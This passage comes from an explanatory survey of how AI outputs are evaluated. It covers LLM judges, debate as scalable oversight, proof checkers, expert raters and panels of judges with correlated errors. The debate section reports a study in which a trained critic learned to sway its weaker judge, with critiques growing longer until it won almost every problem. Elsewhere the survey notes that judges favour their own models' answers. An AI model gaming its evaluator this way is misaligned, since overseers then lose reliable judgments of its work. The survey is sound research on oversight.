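The gap more than doubled, but the judges' task differed between the two columns. Judges were asked to rate an answer's truthfulness when they weren't shown the correct answer, and its consistency with that reference when they were. The correct answers being rated also came from the same answer key as the reference, so a judge could do well by noticing that two texts matched. A judge working this way relies entirely on the reference and would be just as confident if it were wrong.

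A single correct answer is also less informative when many different answers are acceptable. The Google judge, for example, did worse when given one known correct patch than when given a revised rubric. Other material can change a judge's standard. A policy document, for example, can make it too strict.

Guerra and colleagues also tested information of more doubtful value. An AI model answered a question, saw the opinions of six fictional people and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer twice, with and without those opinions in view. Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when it saw six correct opinions and lower ratings when it saw six wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini tended to do the reverse. The judges could have ignored the opinions. Since the extra information shifted their ratings in opposite directions, there is no reason to think they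 all used it well.

### Debate

In most real cases, nobody can give the evaluator the right answer. Debate is one proposal for supplying other useful information. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Proponents hope that each side will expose the other's errors, and that true claims will be easier to defend than false ones. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

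In early experiments, researchers made the judge weaker by withholding information. Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

| Judge's help | LLM judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
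| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When the researchers selected arguments for persuasiveness, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. This supports the idea that opposition keeps persuasive models from misleading judges. The experiment is weaker evidence of how well judges evaluate arguments, because they had never seen the story and also relied on the debaters for pieces of it. A verified quotation showed that the words were in the story, but not whether the debater had chosen them fairly.

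Later studies gave the judge the same material as the debaters, and debate's advantage became less reliable. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), tested debate in mathematics, coding and logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), summarises this work as finding that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when nothing was hidden from the judge.

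In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. A stronger model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge who could see the whole problem gave a verdict. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge treated its claims as something to check. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges checked far less themselves once they could read a critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the finding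 fits Good's assumptions well, since testimony helps an evaluator who weighs it correctly and can harm one who relies on it instead of checking.

Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the human participants began with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve after a session with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is modest, since guessing would score 50%.

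LLM judges had mixed results after the debate. When the researchers gave the models no false beliefs to start from, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. An ideal reasoner could have ignored the debate and kept its original score.

Debate may be more useful over a long period of training than in a single judgment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems with a weaker model as its judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. The trained model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. But the critic also learned to influence the judge.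 In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors.

### What tools can settle

Tools give an evaluator facts that do not depend on how persuasive anyone is, but each tool settles a narrower question than the one the evaluator is trying to answer.

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs someone tried. One crash on a valid input is enough to show that the program is faulty. Passing every test does not prove it correct, because there may be a bug in a case nobody tested, or the tests may check for the wrong behaviour.

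A proof checker is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, and it covers every case at once. It rejects a proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps, so a faulty proof is very unlikely to pass, however confidently or elegantly it is written. The program cannot check a proof in ordinary prose, even a correct one, until someone translates it into a formal language.

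Mistakes can survive in the translation. The twin prime conjecture, which has gone unproved for well over a century, holds that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. Suppose someone writes this in Lean and leaves out the condition that p is larger than n. The statement is now trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. The checker will correctly certify it, but cannot detect that the author meant something else.

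In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with Lean proofs. Lean checks the individual steps of those proofs, so a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the claim in the manuscript. For the other manuscripts, someone has to follow the argument itself. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, The Next Web reported.

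Web search settles less than either of these tools. It can show that a source exists and what it contains, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the source is reliable, whether it applies to the question, and what it means if the search finds nothing.

### When research increases misplaced confidence

Recchia and colleagues tested what people do when they have both time and web search. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question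 online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

Each participant spent roughly 16 hours on research in total. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants could have scored slightly higher by always agreeing with it.

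The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer. Participants' estimates still improved across all questions, but that is a weak sign of good checking. Because GPT-4 was usually right, anyone who grew more confident in everything it wrote would also have improved on average.

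Participants' explanations suggest the problem was that many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the model. That is good evidence only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. If a search would expose a wrong answer just 20% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one, finding no contradiction should raise a 75% confidence only to about 79%. The research questions were of limited help, since experts thought only 39% of those offered for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

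Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The design does not fully establish this, because every participant saw GPT-4's answer before searching, so the study could not test what people would have concluded from the same research without it. GPT-4 was also wrong on only 12 questions, and on some of these the easiest material to find may have favoured the wrong answer. Either explanation would weaken the claim that more research makes a better evaluator.

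A smaller experiment by the same team had a similar result. Its 192 participants could question GPT-3.5 freely before answering, and they scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's own score. All of these people were working outside their own fields. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker in expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate.

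## Ranking by expertise in the field

The participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies worked outside their own fields, and doing research did not make them more accurate than GPT-4. The case for ranking by expertise is that intelligence and diligence cannot fully replace knowledge of a field. A developer from outside a project can read a patch carefully, run every test and still not know that some users rely on the behaviour it removes, because nothing in the patch indicates this. A maintainer who has dealt with those users sees the problem at once and can explain why it matters more than an awkward variable name.

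People ranked judges by expertise long before AI. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked whose opinions of art should count. He answered that true judges reason well, perceive fine details, have long practice with the art, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. To show what he meant by perceiving fine details, he retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other detects iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom.

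Hume did not explain how to weigh these qualities against each other, so his list gives only a partial order and does not rank a critic with long practice and strong prejudices against a fair-minded beginner. He relied on the joint verdict of judges with all five qualities, who he admitted are rare. His story also depends on the key, which let people who could not taste the iron confirm that the taster was right. People who evaluate AI outputs often have no such confirmation.

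### Professional translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers tested the value of expertise some years before LLM judges became common. In 2018, Microsoft researchers used ratings from bilingual crowd workers to claim that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers who were not translators. Both groups ranked the human translation above Microsoft's, but the gap was almost three times as large for the professionals. The professionals also agreed with each other more, although their kappa was only 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the others.

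Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had people rate translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The test covered 1,418 passages translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English, each with ten translations, including two or three by people.

Crowd workers and six professionals for each language pair rated the translations from 0 to 6. Another six professionals marked individual errors, up to five per passage. Both professional groups could see the whole document. A major error, such as a mistranslation that changed the meaning, added 5 penalty points, and most minor errors, such as a clumsy phrase, added 1. Text too garbled to mark received 25. The researchers also had the original WMT ratings, which came from crowd workers for Chinese to English and from a mix of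 researchers and translators for English to German.

The table shows where each group placed the human translations among the ten.

| Human translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
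| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

Both professional groups ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The paraphrased translation was an existing one that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, while professionals can tell that a free translation is correct. The correlation across systems between the original WMT ratings and the marked errors was low for English to German and negative for Chinese to English.

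The two groups that used the 0–6 scale give the best evidence about expertise, because they had the same instructions. For English to German, the crowd's average scores for the ten translations spanned only 0.46 points, while the professionals' spanned 1.84. The professionals' simple ratings also ranked the translations in almost the same order as the marked errors did, so the error scheme was not the main reason for the new ranking. The scheme's advantage was that it separated systems of similar quality and showed what was wrong with them. In German, for example, the machines lost more than four times as many points to mistranslation as the human translators did.

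Automatic metrics, programs that score translations, provided the most surprising result. When they ranked only the machine systems, most came closer to the professionals' error scores than the original WMT ratings did. But they could not see that the human translations were better. When Freitag and colleagues added those to the English-to-German comparison, the metrics' average rank correlation with the error scores fell from 0.64 to 0.12. (A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.)

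Freitag and colleagues used the marked errors as their reference, and that choice has some independent support. The professionals who gave simple ratings were different people from those who marked the errors, and the metrics tended to agree better with the error scores than with the WMT ratings.

Expertise does not always change the result. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) tested the best systems from the 2019 competition. On German to English, two translators preferred one of the human translations to the machine's, while the one non-translator chose the machine's 66% of the time and the human one 19%. On English to Russian, translators and non-translators both preferred the human translation and had nearly identical levels of agreement.

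Translation researchers have adopted much of Freitag and colleagues' method. WMT began using professional error marking to assess automatic metrics in 2021, and developers now train metrics on the results. In 2024, its main competition moved to a cheaper scheme, error span annotation, in which raters highlight errors, label them major or minor, and score the passage out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues, who proposed it, reported that it matched the quality of the full error-marking scheme without needing specialists in that scheme. Good instructions may therefore replace some of the training, though raters still need to know both languages well.

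### How often experts agree

Experts in the same field can reach different verdicts on the same output, which suggests that they notice different errors or weigh them differently. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, has physicians decide whether a chatbot's response meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 such cases, most judged by two physicians, and found disagreement in 22.5% of them. Since physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, that gives a kappa of slightly under 0.4.

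Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and physicians disagreed most about responses of middling quality. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguous, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Some disagreement may therefore come from gaps or ambiguity in the conversations, although missing information explained only about 3% of it.

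OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found a similar level of agreement on a wider range of work, covering 44 occupations and tasks such as writing reports and designing parts. Experts compared finished work without being told whether a person or a model had produced it, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree at least 50% of the time, so the grader's five-point shortfall is about a quarter of the experts' advantage over guessing.

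In HealthBench, agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both among physicians and between physicians and models. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared three frontier models with physicians on five tasks, and the result depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best frontier model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
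| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Reasoning about virtual patients | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Real emergency cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Choosing the best model for each task makes the models look better than they are, because identifying the best one requires physicians to grade some answers first. On the 19-point rubric, the other two frontier models agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time.

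Buckley and colleagues then trained a 32B model on physicians' scores. Training on 93 scored responses to two cases raised its agreement with physicians on the same rubric from 46% to 61%. The model probably learned little medicine from two cases, so much of the improvement must have come from learning how these physicians used the rubric. A judge trained this way also copies the physicians' mistakes. Buckley and colleagues suspect that their model gave credit for one doubtful diagnosis because the original physicians had been lenient.

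A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so physicians' disagreement is not necessarily the ceiling on performance that Borgohain and Mariathas describe. Suppose every output is either good or bad, and two experts are each right 82% of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree with each other on about 70% of outputs (0.82² + 0.18²), while a grader that is always right agrees with each of them on 82%.

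*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in its later experiments, rankings based on an LLM's rubrics had a median correlation of 0.42 to 0.46 with clinicians' rankings, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians. A more accurate grader would produce this pattern, but so would one that repeats mistakes clinicians share.

Agreement rates also don't show whether an evaluator errs by being too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians agreed on 74% of 50 answers, and all four LLM judges accepted more answers than the stricter clinician did. A hospital that used those judges would see a higher safety rate than the stricter clinician would report.

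### Repeatable scores that differ from an expert panel's

An evaluator's repeatability is easy to measure because measuring it requires no experts. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, tested whether repeatability indicates how closely an evaluator's scores match an expert panel's. They used 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, with AI models playing both counsellor and client. Fifteen counselling experts, 11 of them with at least ten years' experience, rated the sessions from 1 to 5, and each session received eight to ten ratings. Four LLM evaluators scored every session three times.

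The table covers overall quality and how well the counsellor responds when a client argues against changing. Repeatability is an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 if repeated scores for a session are identical and is near 0 if they differ as much as scores for different sessions.

| Evaluator | Repeatability, overall quality | Points above panel, overall quality | Repeatability, specific skill | Points above panel, specific skill |
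|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 1.53 | 0.66 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | 1.93 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Fable 5 | 0.81 | 1.37 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

On the specific skill, Claude Opus 4.8's scores were the least repeatable but the closest to the panel's. On overall quality, the evaluators with more repeatable scores were also closer to the panel, but even the best one scored more than a point too high on a five-point scale, and averaging more of its scores would not have corrected that.

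A constant difference from the experts' scores would not affect comparisons between counsellors, but three of the four evaluators also got an important comparison wrong. The experts gave GPT-4-turbo 2.39 for overall quality when it had minimal instructions, and 3.22 when a structured prompt made it reflect the client's words before asking questions. GPT-5.5 gave the same two sets of sessions 4.61 and 4.14. Fable 5 also scored the minimal version higher, as did Claude Opus 4.8 by a tiny margin. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores were furthest from the experts', ranked the two versions in the same order as they did.

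The written comments suggest why. Experts objected to advice that came too early and to shallow responses to emotion, while the LLM evaluators often rewarded a respectful tone and quick progress towards a plan. In one of the minimal sessions, a man says his new supervisor is too strict. The counsellor soon offers advice, the client accepts it, and the two spend most of the session exchanging thanks and encouragement. This may seem supportive to a reader who does not know what a counsellor should do.

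Kiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the panel is an imperfect reference. Individual experts agreed poorly about overall quality (an intraclass correlation of 0.25) and hardly at all about the specific skill (0.03), partly because the simulated clients rarely resisted. The evidence on that skill is therefore weak, but it is better on overall quality because averaging eight to ten ratings removes much of the disagreement between individual experts.

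### How a novice can choose between experts

Choosing an expert is harder for someone who lacks the expertise to check the choice. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that when two experts disagree, a novice can draw on five kinds of evidence: their arguments, their credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, their track records, and the views of other experts.

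Novices often cannot judge experts' arguments, because these rest on facts only experts know. Goldman thought novices might still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. That sign is less useful with AI evaluators, because a language model can write a fluent reply to almost any objection, even a correct one. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment gained only modestly from reading a debate between two models.

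Counting how many other experts agree helps only if they are somewhat independent of one another. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence, even if there are a thousand of them. Similar training can have the same effect on LLM judges, even though they don't follow one another. All four LLM evaluators in the counselling study rated overall quality higher than the panel did, so a novice who gave each evaluator and the panel one vote would have sided with the models by four to one.

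Credentials are easier to check. GDPval's experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. The nearest equivalent for a model is a benchmark score. Either can show that an evaluator knows the field, but a novice must trust whoever wrote the quiz or benchmark. Even benchmarks written by experts sometimes have wrong answers in the key.

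A novice can often discover an evaluator's interests without understanding the field. GDPval's automated grader is built on an OpenAI model, and it agreed less with human experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers. Buckley and colleagues found no consistent sign of this bias in three medical judges. People have interests too. For example, Kiuchi heads the association that funded the counselling study. Such an interest is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

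Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence available to a novice. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens. Some AI outputs allow similar checks. A patch may crash after a reviewer has approved it, and a later test may confirm a diagnosis. No similar check can settle whether a counselling session or an essay was good. A track record can also go out of date, since a judge that caught most of a weak model's errors may miss most of a stronger one's, as Zhou and colleagues found in maths.

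### Knowing a field and knowing how to grade

Expertise makes one evaluator stronger than another only within a field. A cardiologist is a better judge of advice about heart disease than a software maintainer, but a worse judge of code patches. Some outputs need more than one kind of expert. If a model writes an app that calculates drug doses, a pharmacist may miss a fault in the code and a programmer may miss a dangerous dose.

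Even a single field may be too broad for ranking evaluators by expertise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite older research on clinical reasoning, which found that a physician's performance on one case did not predict performance on the next. In their own study, they tested whether physicians disagreed less when grading within their specialty and found no effect. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

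Knowing a field is also different from being able to grade work in it. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) call domain knowledge "necessary but not sufficient" and test candidates on sample cases before letting them grade. They have an interest in this claim because they work with Forum AI, a company that builds evaluators from expert judgment, but they also cite independent research. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable when a field has patterns to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A physician may get that feedback from treating patients, but not from grading a chatbot's reply to an invented patient, because there is no outcome to observe.

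Training and explicit procedures can help. In earlier studies of the type of counselling that Kiuchi and colleagues examined, raters received 39 to 40 hours of training, though their agreement on some qualities was still only fair. At Google, a shared, carefully revised rubric was associated with much higher agreement about patches. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research, going back to Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple rules often predicted outcomes better than clinicians who relied on unstructured judgment. Training in a craft may also change what people like, so trained writers can prefer different texts than general readers do.

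Even trained professionals using a detailed scheme differ in how harshly they mark. When Freitag and colleagues had six professionals mark errors in Chinese-to-English translations, the harshest gave about 80% more error points than the most lenient. Whether a translation met a fixed standard could therefore depend on which professional marked it.

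## Ranking by numbers: votes, averages and discussion

When one professional marks almost twice as harshly as another, the obvious remedy is to average the marks of several. The argument for ranking a panel above its members is that judges who err independently tend to make different mistakes, which cancel out. If one of three reviewers skips a file and misses a bug, the other two will probably see it and outvote her.

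Pooling also works when nobody knows which judge is best. The squared error of the judges' average score is never larger than the average of their squared errors. Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10 and two judges give it 3 and 7. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Their mean score is also 5, and its squared error is only 1. A developer who has no reference evaluator and would otherwise pick a judge at random therefore has good reason to average them all.

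### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out how voting affects accuracy. His theorem assumes that an odd number of judges choose between two verdicts, that every judge has the same probability of being right, and that their errors are independent. If that probability is above 50%, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

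Take three judges who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. The same calculation gives these results:

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
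| 70% | 78% | 90% |

Below 50% the theorem reverses, and adding judges makes the majority more reliably wrong.

This can happen even when every judge is right most of the time overall. Suppose two-thirds of the questions are easy and each judge gets 90% of them right, while the other third contain a trap and each judge gets only 30% right. Each judge is then right 70% of the time, as in the last row of the table. A majority of three is right 72% of the time, but a majority of nine is right only 70% of the time. A very large panel would be right 67% of the time, because it would get every easy question right and every trap wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues found the same limit when a single judge repeated its own verdicts.

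A panel can also use a rule other than majority vote. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries of LLM judges that accept a generated database query only if every judge accepts it. Suppose three independent judges each accept 90% of good queries and 30% of bad ones. A majority vote accepts 97% of the good queries and 22% of the bad ones, while a unanimous vote accepts 73% and 3%. Requiring unanimity lets through far fewer bad queries but rejects far more good ones, so neither rule is better on both error rates.

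### The effective number of judges

Judges who share training, sources or habits make some of the same mistakes. To see what this costs, suppose there are n judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

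The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would vary as little as the panel's:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example above with easy and trap questions, any two judges are both wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the traps, which is 17% of all questions. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would be 0.3², or 9%. The covariance is the difference, 0.08, and dividing it by the variance of one judge's errors (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) gives a correlation of 0.38. Nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.38), or about 2.2 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones.

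The formula measures how much an average varies, which is only part of what makes a panel accurate. In the worked case, nine judges count as 2.2, but their majority vote is no more accurate than one judge. The formula also leaves out any bias that is the same on every item. For example, averaging the four LLM evaluators that Kiuchi and colleagues tested would not remove their shared tendency to score generously. Users can also share a blind spot that a few expert testers would notice, and collecting many more user ratings may not correct it.

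### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences from each of two collections, MNLI and SNLI, and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. On a third collection, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations for an event. One hundred people had labelled every item, and their most common answer served as the reference. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

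| Items | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel barely matched its best member on MNLI and fell below it everywhere else. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the judges were unanimous, 9.1% of their verdicts were wrong.

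Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved the panel in six cases out of nine.

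Part of the correlation could come from the reference labels. People often disagreed about these items, and when the most common human answer is doubtful, good judges will be marked wrong together. Kohli therefore looked separately at the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the effective number rose only to 2.7. It was also low on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from a divided crowd, so doubtful labels can explain only some of the result.

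A comparison with the best judge also somewhat understates the value of the panel, because finding the best judge requires the correct answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so voting beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. A developer with no labelled data would therefore benefit from voting, but one with a few hundred labelled examples could probably do better by finding the strongest judge and using it alone.

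*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reported a similar result for a different kind of grading. It compared juries, which took the median of several verdicts, with the most accurate judge in each, and no jury did significantly better on any set of items. On 83 items where a specialised judging model called Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer 82 times.

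### How many people 32 judges can replace

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three collections of language questions with a larger and newer panel of 32 models from ten companies. The panel included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model judged 1,000 items from each collection. The researchers compared the share of models that chose each answer with the share of the 100 people who did, instead of counting each verdict as right or wrong.

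Suppose 60% of people choose the first answer to an item, 30% the second and 10% the third. If m people are drawn at random, the expected squared distance between their shares and the true shares is (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / m, or 0.54/m. If 90% of the LLM judges choose the first answer and 10% the second, their squared distance is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.14. The panel is therefore as close to the true shares as about 3.9 randomly drawn people would be on average (0.54/0.14).

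By this measure, averaged over all items, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding more judges of the same kind without limit would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a second measure, which captures how varied the judges' departures from the human shares were, the panel was worth between 4.2 and 6.5 people. These figures are higher because judges can depart from the human answers in many directions and still be far from them on average. A separate test with 32 judges on toxic comments gave lower values of 1.5 and 2.8.

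This measure penalises a panel for agreeing more than people do. If all 32 judges chose the first answer in the example, their squared distance would be 0.26 and they would be worth only 2.1 people, even though they had found the majority view. The numbers therefore do not mean that three people would choose the most popular answer as often as the panel. The penalty is appropriate when a developer also wants to know how people disagree, but misleading when one answer is correct.

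The choice of judges mattered more than the size of the panel. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five and of seven with panels of the most accurate individual judges. On all four sets of items, replacing at most two of those top judges with lower-ranked ones improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's departures from the human shares more varied. The replaced judges ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can therefore be a better addition than a strong one that repeats the panel's existing mistakes. Li and colleagues chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

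### When panels help

The idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones became popular after Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reported in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that it worked better and cost less. They pooled the verdicts of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared this panel with GPT-4. On three sets of factual questions, the judges decided whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. The table shows each evaluator's kappa with human raters.

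| Evaluator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Panel of three | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo and agreed more closely with human judgments. Most of that lead came from the individual members, each of which beat GPT-4 on at least two of the three datasets. The panel's kappa was about 0.01 higher than its best member's on the first two datasets and slightly lower on the third. GPT-4 could also have done better, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.63 to 0.73.

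Pooling helped more when the task was to rank chatbots. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from people's votes, compared with 0.88 for its best members and 0.82 for GPT-4. The judges favoured different chatbots, often their own model, and averaging dilutes preferences that the judges do not share.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) also found that larger panels usually did better, using open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges on 12 datasets. Going from two judges to the full panel of 11 or 20 reduced errors on 11 of the 12 datasets, and raised accuracy by 5.5 to 10 points on the six that required a yes-or-no verdict or a choice between two answers. The exception was Review-5K, where judges give scores and the average error rose from 1.60 to 1.86.

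These gains do not contradict Kohli's results. The smaller panels were chosen at random from the full one, so the comparison shows that many judges beat two typical ones, but it doesn't show whether they beat the best single judge. Shin and Sala also weighted the votes. They rewrote answers to change the formatting or length while trying to keep the quality the same, measured how much each judge's scores moved, and generally gave less weight to judges whose scores moved a lot. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a plain majority of all 20 judges was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance, while the weighted panel was right 64.6% of the time.

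A panel is most likely to beat its best member when the members are about equally good and their errors differ. Even full independence does not help if one judge is far ahead. If three independent judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, so it is best to follow the first judge alone. The judges in Verga and colleagues' panel were close in quality, and the panel lost only on the set of questions where its best member had a clear lead.

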